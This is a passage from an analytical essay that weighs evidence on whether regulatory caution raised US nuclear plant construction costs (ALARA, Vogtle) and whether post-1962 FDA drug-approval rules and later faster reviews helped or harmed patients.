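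As for whether the new requirements were excessive, Cohen points out that the regulators of 1967 to 1973 thought their plants were safe enough, and says later research was mostly reassuring, apart from the lessons of Three Mile Island. But those regulators had missed some serious dangers, so at least some of the new requirements corrected real mistakes. *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), from IFP, a think tank that wants more nuclear power built, notes that American designers had not considered earthquakes until a company proposed a plant at Bodega Bay, near the San Andreas fault. Tornado standards came only after someone applied to build where tornadoes were common.

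### Where the extra money went

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) gives the most careful breakdown of the increase. The researchers first collected the overnight costs (construction costs excluding interest) of 107 American plants. These costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Engineers usually expect later plants of the same design to be cheaper, so the researchers looked separately at the four standard designs with the most capacity. Costs rose for all four, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

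They then took 61 cost accounts for one type of Westinghouse reactor, from the same federal database that Cohen used. For each account they divided its own increase between 1976 and 1987 by the increase for the whole plant:

share of account i = (cost of i in 1987 − cost of i in 1976) / (total in 1987 − total in 1976).

Indirect costs accounted for 72% of the cost increase. These are the costs of supporting construction, such as engineering, purchasing, scheduling, supervision, temporary buildings and payroll taxes. Direct costs are the materials, equipment and labour that go into the plant's physical parts. Each item's share is its own increase divided by the total increase, so if the total rose by $1,000 per kilowatt and supervision by $150, supervision's share would be 15%.

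Changing a rule during construction can add far more to indirect costs than to direct ones. Suppose a builder has poured the wall between a main cable and its backup, and the NRC then decides that the two must be further apart. The cable is cheap, but engineers have to redraw the route and check that the new supports would survive an earthquake. Workers may have to cut into the concrete, an inspector has to approve the result, and a clerk has to record it. Meanwhile, the electricians and the pipefitters who need the room next have to wait. Cohen says that delaying a plant's completion typically cost more than $1 million a day, so a $5 million change that held up completion by two months would have cost about $65 million in total.

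Cohen reports that builders also added features in anticipation of rules that never came. A supervisor who would once have moved a pipe a few inches to clear a valve now had to ask the engineers at head office while welders waited.

According to the database, indirect costs rose because of new safety regulations and standards, owners' and designers' reactions to them, rework, strict quality assurance, managers' preoccupation with inspections, and low morale. That list supports Cohen. But the 72% doesn't measure the effect of regulation alone, because poor planning also leads to supervision and rework. Workers surveyed at six plants blamed 27% of their unproductive time on missing materials and tools, a problem Eash-Gates and colleagues consider largely independent of safety rules.

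To get closer to causes, the researchers modelled one structure in detail, the steel and concrete containment building that would hold in radioactive gas after an accident. In simplified form, the direct cost of each material is

volume × (price of material + hourly wage / volume placed per hour).

If a worker earns $60 an hour and places half a cubic metre of concrete in that time, labour costs $120 per cubic metre. If the worker places concrete half as fast, labour costs $240 per cubic metre, with the same design and wage. Something close to this happened at nuclear sites between 1976 and 1987, when the amount of concrete placed per hour of work fell by 50% and the amount of steel fell by 40%. Productivity in American construction as a whole fell by only about 14% over the period studied. The placement rate at nuclear sites dropped most sharply between 1979 and 1980, just after Three Mile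 Island.

Eash-Gates and colleagues then assigned each change to a likely cause. For 1976 to 2017, they attributed about 30% of the increase to safety staff and inspections interfering with work on site, about 30% to research and redesign, and about 40% to other productivity losses from causes such as falling morale and late deliveries.

The first 30%, which people quote as the cost of regulation, covers only the direct cost of the containment building. That building made up 3–4% of a plant's cost between 1976 and 1988, and four fifths of its cost increase came after 1987. People often apply the figure too broadly, as IFP does when it presents it as a share of the whole cost increase between 1976 and 1988. Regulation's share of the building's increase could also be higher than 30%. Westinghouse's later design has a steel shell five times as thick, partly so that air can cool the reactor without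 an operator's help in an emergency. The researchers count this as redesign, although safety was one of its aims.

### ALARA and the other safety rules

ALARA concerns radiation doses when a plant is running normally. Most of the rules in Cohen's ratchet are meant to prevent accidents or limit the damage from them.

Seismic rules require pipe restraints and stronger structures. Fire rules require barriers, and more distance between a safety system and its backup. Quality assurance rules require the builder to prove that each part matches the drawings. At the Diablo Canyon plant in California, this meant recording which reel each length of safety-related wire came from. After Three Mile Island, the NRC added requirements for new and half-built plants.

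Researchers can roughly estimate what some of these cost. They can price quality assurance by comparing nuclear-grade work with ordinary work. IFP quotes an estimate that quality control makes up 23% of the cost of a nuclear plant's concrete and 41% of the cost of its structural steel. Researchers can also compare cost estimates from before and after Three Mile Island to price the changes that followed. IFP says these changes added about 10% to labour costs and 15% to material costs for a new plant, while Cohen says they added only a few percent to the total.

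For the rest, the studies give only totals. IFP cites a 1980 estimate that all new regulation between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s raised the cost of a plant by 176%, but much of that period came before ALARA or its forerunner.

These breakdowns can't show ALARA's share of the cost, because they sort costs by component and type of spending. They record an extra foot of concrete the same way whether the designer added it to reduce a worker's dose or to stop an aircraft. Devanney concedes that he can't name the regulation that generates the costs, because "there is no single regulation". He blames a whole style of regulation, which he says regulators use ALARA to justify. He may be right, but cost accounts can't confirm it, and it isn't clear that repealing ALARA would change that style.

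### Other countries

If the dose rule itself made plants expensive, they should be expensive wherever it applies. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) gives overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built. Using that data, Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* reports that US costs rose from about $1,000 per kilowatt in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for later plants. Costs rose much less in most of the other countries, and in South Korea they fell continuously.

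South Korea also requires its plants to optimise doses, following the same international advice as most countries. So a country can require plants to reduce doses below the legal limit and still build reactors cheaply. The Breakthrough Institute, where Lovering and Nordhaus worked, attributes South Korea's success to starting with large, proven foreign reactors and having a single utility design, build, own and run its plants.

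Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, who had written some of the earlier studies of American and French costs, thought the comparison badly flawed. In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (2016), they object that overnight costs leave out interest, which matters a great deal for a plant that takes ten years to build. Interest made up about 35% of the total cost of American plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65% for those begun a decade later, according to Eash-Gates and colleagues. At those rates, a plant with an overnight cost of $1 billion would have cost about $1.5 billion including interest if begun in the mid-1960s, and $2.9 billion if begun a decade later.

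The critics also point out that South Korea is the only one of the seven countries where costs clearly fell in the modern era, and that its figures come from the utility and were not independently audited. The French figures, they add, leave out €10 billion of engineering and start-up costs. In *Apples and oranges*, Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) replied that their critics had confused trends in actual costs with the gap between estimated and final costs. The Breakthrough Institute has since put the data online, which answers a complaint that nobody could check them, but the South Korean figures still have no independent audit.

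This dispute makes the South Korean evidence suggestive rather than strong. The evidence is also consistent with American officials applying the same principle more harshly, which is roughly what Devanney believes. He notes that France gave its state utility control of its programme and kept overnight costs below $2,000 per kilowatt until 1980. But French costs later rose with each new class of reactor, as the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* points out. The latest French design has two containment structures to guard against accidents, while earlier designs had fewer layers of protection.

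Comparing plants within the United States avoids relying on unaudited foreign data. Among the American plants completed after Three Mile Island, St Lucie 2 in Florida took six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, less than a third as much as the most expensive ones. The NRC regulated all of them under the same ALARA principle. St Lucie 2's low cost might have been luck, but Cohen's group of best projects also suggests that builders could complete plants for much less under the same rules.

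### Vogtle 3 and 4

The most recent American case, a pair of reactors at Plant Vogtle in Georgia, cost $36 billion including financing and took 15 years. Both figures are more than double the original estimates, according to *What Was Learned from Building New Nuclear Reactors?*, a Power Magazine article by Don Grace, who led construction monitoring for the state's utility regulator. Together the reactors produce about 2,200 megawatts, so they cost around $16,000 per kilowatt.

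Much of what went wrong at Vogtle had little to do with the NRC. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that Georgia Power began work in 2009 without a completed design and by 2012 was in several legal disputes with its contractors over rising costs. The supply chain was immature and the workforce untrained, according to an assessment quoted in Nuclear Engineering International. Companies had planned 14 AP1000 reactors, the same type as Vogtle's, and expected to share a factory for prefabricated modules, but the other projects collapsed as gas became cheap and forecasts of demand fell. Westinghouse, which had agreed to build Vogtle at a fixed price, went bankrupt in 2017.

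The utility's own nuclear company then took over. The Vogtle Monitoring Group's *Reasonableness and Prudence Report* (2023) judges that imprudent management after that added about $4 billion to a budget of $17.1 billion, excluding financing. The group told the state in 2018 that the official completion dates were unachievable, and the reactors missed them by well over a year. The group worked for the state's consumer advocates, who had an interest in finding fault, and Grace represented it at the hearings, so his article and its report are not independent of each other.

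Regulation played a part too. In 2009, seven years after Westinghouse applied for approval of its design, the NRC made the company change the containment building to withstand an aircraft strike. IFP notes that people have blamed the change for delays at Vogtle. The builders also submitted 195 requests to amend their licences, according to the NRC's *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons Learned Report*, and NRC staff spent about 53,500 hours on direct inspection. Even at $300 an hour, those hours would cost only about $16 million, far less than the builder spends on compliance and delays.

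One episode shows how hard it is to divide the blame between federal rules and contractors. Contractors fell behind on the paperwork needed to prove that their work met federal safety specifications, and thousands of reports piled up. One state monitor estimated that the backlog delayed the reactors by several months and added about $500 million to their cost, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports. Without the federal requirement there would have been no backlog, but a competent contractor would have filled in the forms as the work went along. The paperwork concerned quality assurance, not ALARA.

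### The plants nobody built

Delays and extra costs also harm people if a utility burns coal because it lacks a reactor. Devanney says coal causes several hundred times as many deaths per unit of electricity as nuclear power. The ratio depends on how many cancers one attributes to Chernobyl, but coal would still be far more dangerous even if he had undercounted nuclear deaths tenfold.

A 1,000-megawatt reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year. If pollution from coal kills 10 people per terawatt-hour and pollution from gas kills one, a reactor that replaced coal would prevent about 80 deaths a year, and one that replaced gas would prevent about 8. By comparison, even if ALARA spared a thousand workers at the plant the full legal dose limit every year, it would prevent only 2.5 fatal cancers a year under the linear no-threshold model. If ALARA were the reason a utility burned coal or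 gas instead of building a reactor, it would be excessive caution by a wide margin, even on the NRC's own assumptions about radiation.

It is hard to show that excessive caution was the reason utilities cancelled reactors. Koomey and colleagues point out that 40% of American nuclear cancellations came before Three Mile Island, when demand growth was already uncertain and competition was changing. A utility that cancelled a reactor because its customers no longer needed the electricity may have burned little or no extra coal. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, is more confident. He finds that costs were falling and construction was accelerating until the late 1960s, and concludes that the world lost substantial benefits when these trends reversed. But the early reactors are a poor guide to what later ones would have cost. Koomey and colleagues observe that many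 were small demonstration plants, and that manufacturers sold others under fixed-price contracts peculiar to those years.

Safety regulation as a whole therefore explains much of the rise in American costs, probably more through changes made during construction than through the safety features themselves. Some of this regulation was surely excessive, though the cost studies don't measure how many accidents it prevented. ALARA's own share looks small. Costs were rising and fixed-price contracts were disappearing before it took effect, other plants under the same rule cost far less, and the best-documented regulatory expenses come from rules about accidents and quality. ALARA could have a larger effect on new designs, whose shielding and layout can still change. A developer could measure this effect by pricing the same reactor both with the measures it had adopted to satisfy ALARA and with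 only those needed to meet the legal limits.

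## Slow drug approval in the United States, 1962 to 1992

Medicines are a better test than reactors of the harm caution can do. Through most of the 1960s, Britain and the United States had similar doctors and many of the same drug companies but different rules for approving drugs, so researchers could compare what patients got in each country. New drugs often reached Americans years later than Britons, a delay critics called the "drug lag". The United States had adopted its rules after a case in which caution was plainly right.

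### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

In September 1960, the drug company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell a sleeping pill called thalidomide, which Europeans were already taking, in the United States. It applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines may be sold in the country. Under a 1938 law, a company had to show only that a drug was safe, and it could start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer reviewing the application, found the safety evidence inadequate. She repeatedly asked for more data, and each request restarted the 60-day period. Late in 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. It harmed thousands of babies in western Europe but very few in the United States, where some doctors had received experimental supplies.

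News reports about Kelsey built public support for a stronger law, according to *Food and drug administration's critical path initiative and innovations in drug development*, and Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments in October 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver had begun his hearings in 1959 with a different complaint, that companies were charging high prices for new drugs that worked no better than old ones. The main new requirement was therefore proof of efficacy, meaning evidence that a drug does what its maker claims.

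The pharmacologists Wardell and Lasagna point out in *Regulation and Drug Development* (1975) that this requirement would not have prevented a disaster like thalidomide, which Kelsey had kept off the US market under the old law. But the amendments also gave the FDA control over experiments on patients, and some Americans had received thalidomide in such experiments.

There was a good case for requiring proof of efficacy anyway. Many patients recover without treatment, so a doctor can prescribe a useless drug for years and believe it works. Doctors thought chaulmoogra oil was reasonably effective against leprosy until controlled trials showed it was little better than a placebo. According to a 1977 article on the Cato Institute's website, companies also made bolder claims and disclosed fewer hazards in Latin America, where they faced less regulation. Even Wardell and Lasagna, who thought the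 FDA had become too strict, accepted that the law had ended the sale of untested new medicines.

### Where the time went

After 1962 a company had to take a new drug through four steps:

1. It tested the drug on animals and sent the FDA the results with a plan for human trials. The FDA could stop or change the trials at any point.
2. It tested the drug on people, usually starting with a few healthy volunteers and ending with large trials in patients. By the mid-1970s the FDA generally wanted two well-run trials that showed a benefit.
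3. It submitted all the evidence in a new drug application. The FDA no longer had to reject the application by a deadline to keep the drug off the market.
4. If the FDA approved the drug, it did so for particular uses, and the company could promote it only for those.

According to *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978), the third step took an average of 7 months in 1962 and 27 months after 1967. The trials also took longer. In the 1950s about one in three drugs tested on people reached the market, but by the 1970s fewer than one in ten did.

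Some of the added time had little to do with caution. Pfizer's applications waited two to twelve months for an administrative review after the FDA's technical experts had finished with them. A survey of 26 companies found an average wait of six months. Wardell and Lasagna think the wait was partly because, before 1972, the agency's statisticians did not look at the evidence until that stage. An agency could remove this kind of delay without approving any additional unsafe drugs.

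The FDA could also move quickly. It approved L-dopa, a major advance in treating Parkinson's disease, before the long-term animal tests were complete, on the understanding that doctors would watch patients closely for harm. By 1975 they had found no unexpected problems in patients monitored for up to five years.

### Wardell's comparison with Britain

Britain responded differently to thalidomide. From 1963 a committee reviewed the safety of new drugs under a voluntary scheme that nearly every company followed. Until a new law took effect in 1971, the government left judgements about efficacy largely to doctors, and it relied more on watching for side effects once a drug was on sale.

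Wardell (1973), in *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, compared the drugs that each country introduced between 1962 and 1971. Nearly four times as many drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States. Among drugs that reached both countries at different times, about twice as many came to Britain first. The gap was widest for heart, lung and gut drugs, diuretics and antibacterials. There was little difference for cancer drugs.

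Some of the delays were long. Cromolyn sodium, which helps prevent asthma attacks, reached Americans five and a half years after it reached the British, and the United States was the fifty-sixth country to get it. The United States was the fifty-first country to get rifampin, one of the least toxic of the highly effective tuberculosis drugs. Tuberculosis still killed more than 6,000 Americans in 1968.

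Beta-blockers, which slow the heart and lower blood pressure, became the best-known example of slow approval. A British company began selling propranolol, the first widely used beta-blocker, in 1965. The FDA approved it about three years later, but only for certain heart rhythm disturbances and two uncommon conditions. It did not approve propranolol for angina, the chest pain caused by a poor blood supply to the heart, until 1973. By 1975 it had still not approved the drug for high blood pressure. It had also temporarily halted large American trials of the other beta-blockers because they were suspected of causing tumours in one strain of mouse.

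An approval date is a rough guide to when patients get a drug. Once propranolol was on sale, American doctors could legally prescribe it for angina, and some surely did. But the company could not give them instructions for that use, and a doctor whose patient came to harm would have had a weaker defence in court. The eight-year gap for angina is therefore an upper limit on the delay patients faced.

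Wardell and Lasagna surveyed specialists at British teaching hospitals to estimate the value of the missing drugs. The specialists expected that without beta-blockers, about two thirds of the angina patients taking them would have worse pain control and a fifth would have a worse outlook. These were guesses by doctors who had chosen the drugs themselves, and many of them noted that nobody knew whether beta-blockers helped angina patients live longer.

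One objection to the comparison is that a country with more new drugs also gets more harmful ones. Wardell and Lasagna looked for drugs sold in Britain but not the United States that were later withdrawn or restricted as toxic. They found three, which had done little damage compared with older medicines such as digitalis. But practolol, a beta-blocker that was also unavailable in the United States, turned out to damage patients' eyes and scar the lining of the abdomen. Its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975, the year their book appeared. American caution about the newer beta-blockers spared some patients serious harm, although the FDA had been worried about tumours rather than these effects.

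The lag continued after Britain's looser rules ended. Regulation's *Rx* (1979), an article by researchers at the University of Rochester, examined nine fields and reports that three to four times as many drugs became exclusively available in Britain as in the United States between 1962 and early 1979. *The Drug Lag*, a study of 1977 to 1987, found that Britain's lead had shrunk to 70 exclusive drugs against 54 for the United States. But it also found that the average delay was 1.9 years in both halves of that decade.

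### Peltzman's estimate of the harm

Wardell's count shows that Americans got fewer drugs, but it doesn't show that the amendments were the reason or that the missing drugs were worth having. The economist Sam Peltzman tried to settle both points in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He started with the number of new chemical entities, meaning drugs whose active compound nobody had sold before. Companies introduced about 41 a year between 1951 and 1962 and 16 a year between 1963 and 1970.

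To estimate what would have happened without the law, he assumed that companies try to close the gap between the number of compounds they want on the market and the number already there:

new drugs in a year = k × (number wanted − number already available).

In the model, the number of new drugs companies want to introduce each year depends on how many prescriptions patients fill and how much they spend on doctors. Peltzman fitted the model to the years 1948 to 1962 and found that companies closed about two thirds of the gap between the actual and wanted numbers each year (k = 0.67). He then entered the prescription and spending figures for later years. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year, 25 more than companies introduced, and he attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments.

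Peltzman valued the missing drugs by consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they did pay. That measure fails if companies had tricked doctors into prescribing useless drugs. Peltzman reasoned that doctors would stop prescribing such drugs as they learned better, so their sales would fall. But the share of sales outside hospitals that new drugs from 1960 to 1962 held in their categories was about 14% a year after their introduction and had barely changed three years later.

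By his estimate, the amendments cost patients $300–400 million a year in lost benefits and about $50 million in higher prices, because old drugs faced less competition. The amendments saved at most about $140 million of spending on ineffective drugs, and probably less than half of that. The net harm was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on the $5 billion that Americans spent on drugs each year.

The argument is weakest in claiming that the amendments caused the entire fall in new drugs. The number had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before Congress passed the law. Peltzman replies that his model accounts for this earlier fall and predicts a recovery that never came. But he fitted it to only fifteen years of data, and, as Grabowski and colleagues object, he attributes the effects of everything else that changed after 1962 to the law. Thalidomide had made doctors warier of new drugs and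 companies warier of selling them, so both might have behaved differently even if Congress had done nothing.

His own figures also suggest that the law screened out some bad drugs. He classified drugs using evaluations by the American Medical Association, counting any drug of unproven effectiveness as ineffective. By this harsh standard, 8 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 were ineffective, compared with 2 of 94 from 1964–70. The numbers are small, and he calculated that the later drugs were no better value overall, but the lower share of ineffective drugs is evidence against his suggestion that an arbitrary quota would have done about as well.

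*Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, a recent argument for faster access to drugs, says Peltzman's 1973 paper found no measurable improvement in safety. That is wrong, because Peltzman left safety to a separate study. He does report that the net loss grew when he accounted for unusually harmful and unusually beneficial drugs in that study.

### Britain as a control

New drugs also became rarer in Britain, France and Germany. Alexander Schmidt, the FDA's commissioner from 1973 to 1976, took this as a sign that researchers everywhere had already made the easier discoveries. Grabowski and colleagues accounted for this possibility by comparing the United States with Britain. If discoveries were getting harder, or if thalidomide had frightened companies, British research should have suffered too, so any extra decline in the United States would better estimate the effect of American rules.

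One measure of research productivity divides the number of new drugs that a country's laboratories discovered and introduced there by the industry's research spending about five years earlier. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, it fell roughly sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain, which makes the extra American decline about twofold.

A regression refined the estimate. In simplified form, it was

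log(new drugs / research spending) = constant − 0.85 × D − British time trend,

where D is 0 before the amendments and 1 afterwards. The trend from British data stands in for everything except regulation. A drop of 0.85 in the natural logarithm means that the same spending produced only e^−0.85, or about 43%, as many drugs, so each drug cost about 2.3 times as much. Other versions of the model gave multiples down to about 1.8. On these estimates regulation explains more than a third of the increase in the cost of a new drug, which leaves a large part to other causes.

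Britain was an imperfect control because it introduced its own safety reviews in 1963, and British companies that hoped to sell in the United States had to meet American requirements too. Both facts would make the estimate too low, because the British trend would include some of regulation's effect. A more serious worry is that the researchers had only two years of British data from before 1962. If those years were unusual, or if American companies had exhausted their best ideas sooner than British ones, the estimate could be too high or too low.

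Later events support the researchers' conclusion, though. Britain tightened its drug rules in 1971, and the productivity of its drug research fell by 58% between 1966–70 and 1970–74, compared with 26% in the United States.

This makes a fairly strong case that the amendments reduced the number of new drugs. The evidence that the amendments made patients worse off is weaker, because Grabowski and colleagues count every new compound equally, whether it saves lives or duplicates a drug already on sale.

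### Counting deaths from delay

Critics of the FDA often express the cost of delay as a death toll:

deaths from delay = deaths prevented per year × years of delay.

Wardell and Lasagna made an early calculation of this kind for nitrazepam, a sleeping pill much less likely than a barbiturate to cause a fatal overdose. For about five years, Britain had a sleeping pill of this type and the United States did not. Sedatives and sleeping pills accidentally killed 1,514 Americans in the two years with full data, which implies at least 3,700 deaths over five years. Not everyone would have switched, but in New Zealand, where a national poisons centre recommended the safer pills, nitrazepam made up a third of sleeping pill prescriptions. Wardell and Lasagna therefore treated a third of the deaths, roughly 1,200, as preventable.

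Retellings leave out the assumption about uptake. Econlib, for example, gives the full 3,700 as the number of Americans who may have died because of the delay. Even the lower figure depends on the assumption that the people who died would have switched as readily as everyone else. The estimates could also be too low, because Wardell and Lasagna thought the official statistics missed many deaths.

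The length of a delay can affect the number of deaths more than the share of patients who take the drug. In a large American trial that ended in 1981, 7.2% of heart-attack survivors who took propranolol, a beta-blocker, died over about two years, compared with 9.8% of those who took a placebo, or 26 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. If 200,000 suitable Americans survived a heart attack each year and all of them took a beta-blocker, the drug would prevent about 5,200 deaths among each year's patients. Europeans could get beta-blockers by 1967, but the FDA first approved one for heart-attack survivors in November 1981. On these assumptions, the 14-year delay would mean about 73,000 deaths.

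But European doctors did not know in 1967 that these drugs prolonged life after a heart attack. A trial of practolol suggested it in 1975, and a Norwegian trial of another beta-blocker, timolol, gave much firmer evidence in April 1981. Counting from 1975 and assuming a third of patients would have taken the drug gives about 10,000 deaths. Counting from April 1981 gives about 1,000. The highest estimate overstates the FDA's responsibility because it includes deaths from before anyone knew of this benefit. The lowest may understate it, because the agency's halt to American trials could have delayed the discovery.

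Early confidence about a benefit can also be misplaced. Wardell and Lasagna called the evidence for propranolol in high blood pressure unequivocal, and the drug does lower blood pressure. But a British trial in older patients, published in 1992, found that a beta-blocker did little to prevent strokes and nothing to prevent coronary events such as heart attacks, according to *Hypertension, the changing pattern of drug usage*. Estimating lives saved from lower blood pressure alone would have overstated the harm from delay for those patients.

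A fair total would also subtract the deaths and injuries that delay prevented. Practolol belongs in that column, and so does thalidomide.

### Hearings, headlines and reputation

Schmidt took over the FDA while some of its employees were complaining to Congress about how it was run, and he and his deputies were soon testifying at hearings, according to the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. In October 1974 he told the National Press Club that he could not find one case in the FDA's history of a congressional committee investigating its failure to approve a drug. He said hearings criticising it for approving drugs were too frequent to count. He thought his staff had drawn the obvious lesson that approving a controversial drug would probably bring an investigation and rejecting it would not.

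The commissioner was in a position to see the self-protective caution he described, but he was also under attack from Congress and had a reason to blame Congress for his agency's faults. In the same speech, he denied that the pressure had done much damage, saying that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed stable for 22 years. Grabowski and colleagues answer that most academic lists of important drugs show a significant decline, as does at least one earlier FDA list.

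Patients who missed out on a drug had little chance of being heard, because often even their doctors did not know it existed. Wardell and Lasagna asked doctors in Rochester, New York, about twelve drugs, most of them widely used abroad, and the average doctor had heard of 1.6. Only 6 of 45 doctors in the relevant specialties had heard of salbutamol, the British specialists' first choice for asthma.

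In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter agrees that FDA officials guard their reputation, but he thinks it is useful to everyone else too. Doctors can't check the trials behind each new drug, so they rely partly on the FDA's reputation for being hard to satisfy. Companies also benefit from that trust. An approval that goes badly wrong weakens confidence in the agency's other approvals. On this view, some of the caution that Schmidt described benefits patients by protecting that confidence.

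The benefit is real in principle, and Peltzman had considered a similar one, noting that the amendments might increase demand for new drugs if doctors valued independent proof that drugs worked. The sales figures don't show a large effect. Grabowski and colleagues report that 233 new drugs from 1957–61 captured 20% of the market and that 76 from 1967–71 captured 5.5%, so the average drug's share fell slightly, from about 0.09% to 0.07%. But the thalidomide disaster came between the two periods, and without stricter rules, frightened doctors might have prescribed new drugs even less.

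Carpenter's theory also predicts that the FDA will hurry when delay threatens its reputation. In a 2002 study of drug reviews since the late 1970s, he found that the FDA approved drugs faster when newspapers covered the disease more or when the groups representing its patients were richer. A patient group's wealth doesn't make a drug safer, so this is better evidence of self-protection than Schmidt's speech. It isn't conclusive, because serious diseases get more press coverage and also justify faster review.

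### The AIDS protests

The AIDS epidemic made the people harmed by slow drug approval visible. People with AIDS in the mid-1980s could expect to die within a year or two, knew which drugs companies were testing, and often knew other patients. The activist group ACT UP formed in New York in March 1987. On 11 October 1988, more than a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland, and police arrested over 170 of them. Some protesters carried mock gravestones blaming the agency for their deaths. Activists also studied trial design and argued with officials about it, including whether dying patients should have to risk getting a placebo.

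In 1987 the FDA made it easier for seriously ill patients to get experimental drugs outside trials. In July 1988 it let people import small amounts of unapproved medicines for their own use. That October, days after the protest, it issued rules that let it approve a drug for a life-threatening disease without the usual final round of large trials. From 1989, patients who could not join a trial of didanosine, an early AIDS drug, could get it through an expanded-access programme while the trials continued.

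The protests were only one cause of this. The FDA approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, in March 1987, before ACT UP's first demonstration and less than four months after the company applied. The trial behind it had stopped early because 19 patients on placebo had died, compared with one on AZT. Officials in the Reagan administration also wanted lighter regulation for their own reasons. But because of the activists, the FDA could now be publicly blamed for approving a drug late, and its officials had to answer to people who might die waiting. In 1992 the agency adopted a formal accelerated approval system, and Congress introduced fees on drug companies to pay for more reviewers.

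## What happened when drug approval was made faster

In 1992 Congress introduced fees that let the FDA hire more staff and approve drugs sooner, which made it possible to test whether slow approval had been keeping patients safe. If the long reviews had been catching dangerous drugs, shorter ones should have let more of them through. But if applications had mostly been waiting for someone to read them, faster approval should have added little risk.

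### Fees, staff and deadlines

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act requires a company to pay the FDA when it applies to sell a new drug, whether or not the drug is approved. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million in the 2026 fiscal year. The FDA spends much of the money on reviewers, and in return it commits to deadlines. By 2008 it was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. It can meet a deadline by rejecting a drug or asking for more evidence. No law compels it to meet the deadlines, but Congress has to renew the fees every five years and could let them lapse if the agency kept missing its targets.

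The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. It stayed above ten months partly because each deadline covers only one round of review, and many applications needed more than one. The fees were not the only cause of the fall, since the FDA had already begun to speed up the approval of drugs for AIDS and other deadly diseases.

In 2002, Congress's auditors compared the share of drugs withdrawn for safety reasons before and after the fees. About 3.1% of drugs approved in the eight years before the fees had been withdrawn, compared with about 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after, a difference of one drug in a group of 260. This suggests that the extra months of review had not been preventing many bad approvals. But a drug that harmed a few hundred people counts as much in this comparison as one that harmed tens of thousands.

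### Life-years gained and lost

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, tried to weigh the benefits of faster approval against the harm. They put a dollar value on earlier access to drugs, as Peltzman had done for drugs that never reached the market. They estimated that patients gained $7–20 billion, depending on how much of the benefit companies captured through high prices, and that companies gained $7–11 billion. At $100,000 per year of life, the lower of the two values they used, the total of $14–31 billion equals 140,000 to 310,000 life-years.

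Those life-years were converted from money, so they don't measure how much longer anyone lived. A hay fever pill that arrived early would add to the total. Companies received between a third and a half of the gain, and patients' share was equivalent to 70,000 to 200,000 life-years.

To estimate the harm, Philipson and colleagues looked at nine drugs that the FDA had approved under the new system and that later left the market. They attributed all the harm from these drugs to the fees, as if a slower FDA would have rejected every one. Even on that harsh assumption, they found at most about 56,000 life-years lost.

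The weak point is the count of victims, which was based on reports that doctors, patients and companies send to the FDA when they suspect a drug has caused harm. Most cases go unreported, including about 94% of them for some kinds of drug. A heart attack caused by a drug is especially easy to miss, because an older patient might have had one anyway and the doctor has no particular reason to suspect a painkiller.

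This matters most for Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller that Merck sold from 1999 until 2004, when it withdrew the drug because it raised the risk of heart attacks. From the reports, Philipson and colleagues estimated that Vioxx had killed 1,349 people. In a 2005 study, Graham and colleagues instead compared heart attack rates between Californian patients taking Vioxx and those taking similar painkillers, then scaled the difference up to all American prescriptions. They estimated 88,000 to 140,000 extra heart attacks. If 44% of these were fatal, between 39,000 and 62,000 people died. At 16.2 years of life lost per death, the figure Philipson and colleagues used, patients lost 630,000 to 1 million life-years to Vioxx alone, at least twice the highest estimate of all the life-years gained through the fees.

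Sandra Kweder, an FDA official, dismissed these deaths as the product of a mathematical model with many assumptions. The national total does depend on patients elsewhere resembling those of one Californian health plan. But the estimate from voluntary reports depends on people having reported most of the cases, which is much less plausible.

It is harder to say how many of the deaths faster review caused. A slower FDA would probably have approved Vioxx too, because the clearest evidence against it came from large trials that finished after it was on sale. If the fees brought the drug to market a year earlier without changing when Merck withdrew it, they caused roughly a fifth of the harm, or about 125,000 to 200,000 life-years, which is close to their whole estimated benefit. If the earlier launch also led to earlier discovery of the danger, the fees might have added almost no harm. So whether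 a decade of faster reviews did more good than harm depends heavily on what would have happened to one drug under the old system. Merck and the FDA might also have prevented much of the harm without a longer review by acting sooner on the warning signs after approval.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Other researchers looked for harm across many drugs. The economist Mary Olson found that drugs with shorter reviews had more reports of serious adverse reactions. A 2008 study by Grabowski and Wang found no significant link between review time and safety. Both relied on the same voluntary reports. A drug can get more of these reports because it is new or in the news, as well as because it is dangerous.

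Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) avoided that problem by looking at what the FDA itself did after approving a drug. Of 88 drugs it approved shortly before a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15% later received its most serious warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs.

Those are corrected numbers from KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The first version of the study gave 14% and 3%, and the FDA complained of errors in the data. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five warnings but said the FDA had missed many as well. The dispute matters because the percentages correspond to only about 13 drugs approved near a deadline and 11 others. If four of the 13 belonged in the other group, the rates would be about 11% and 7%.

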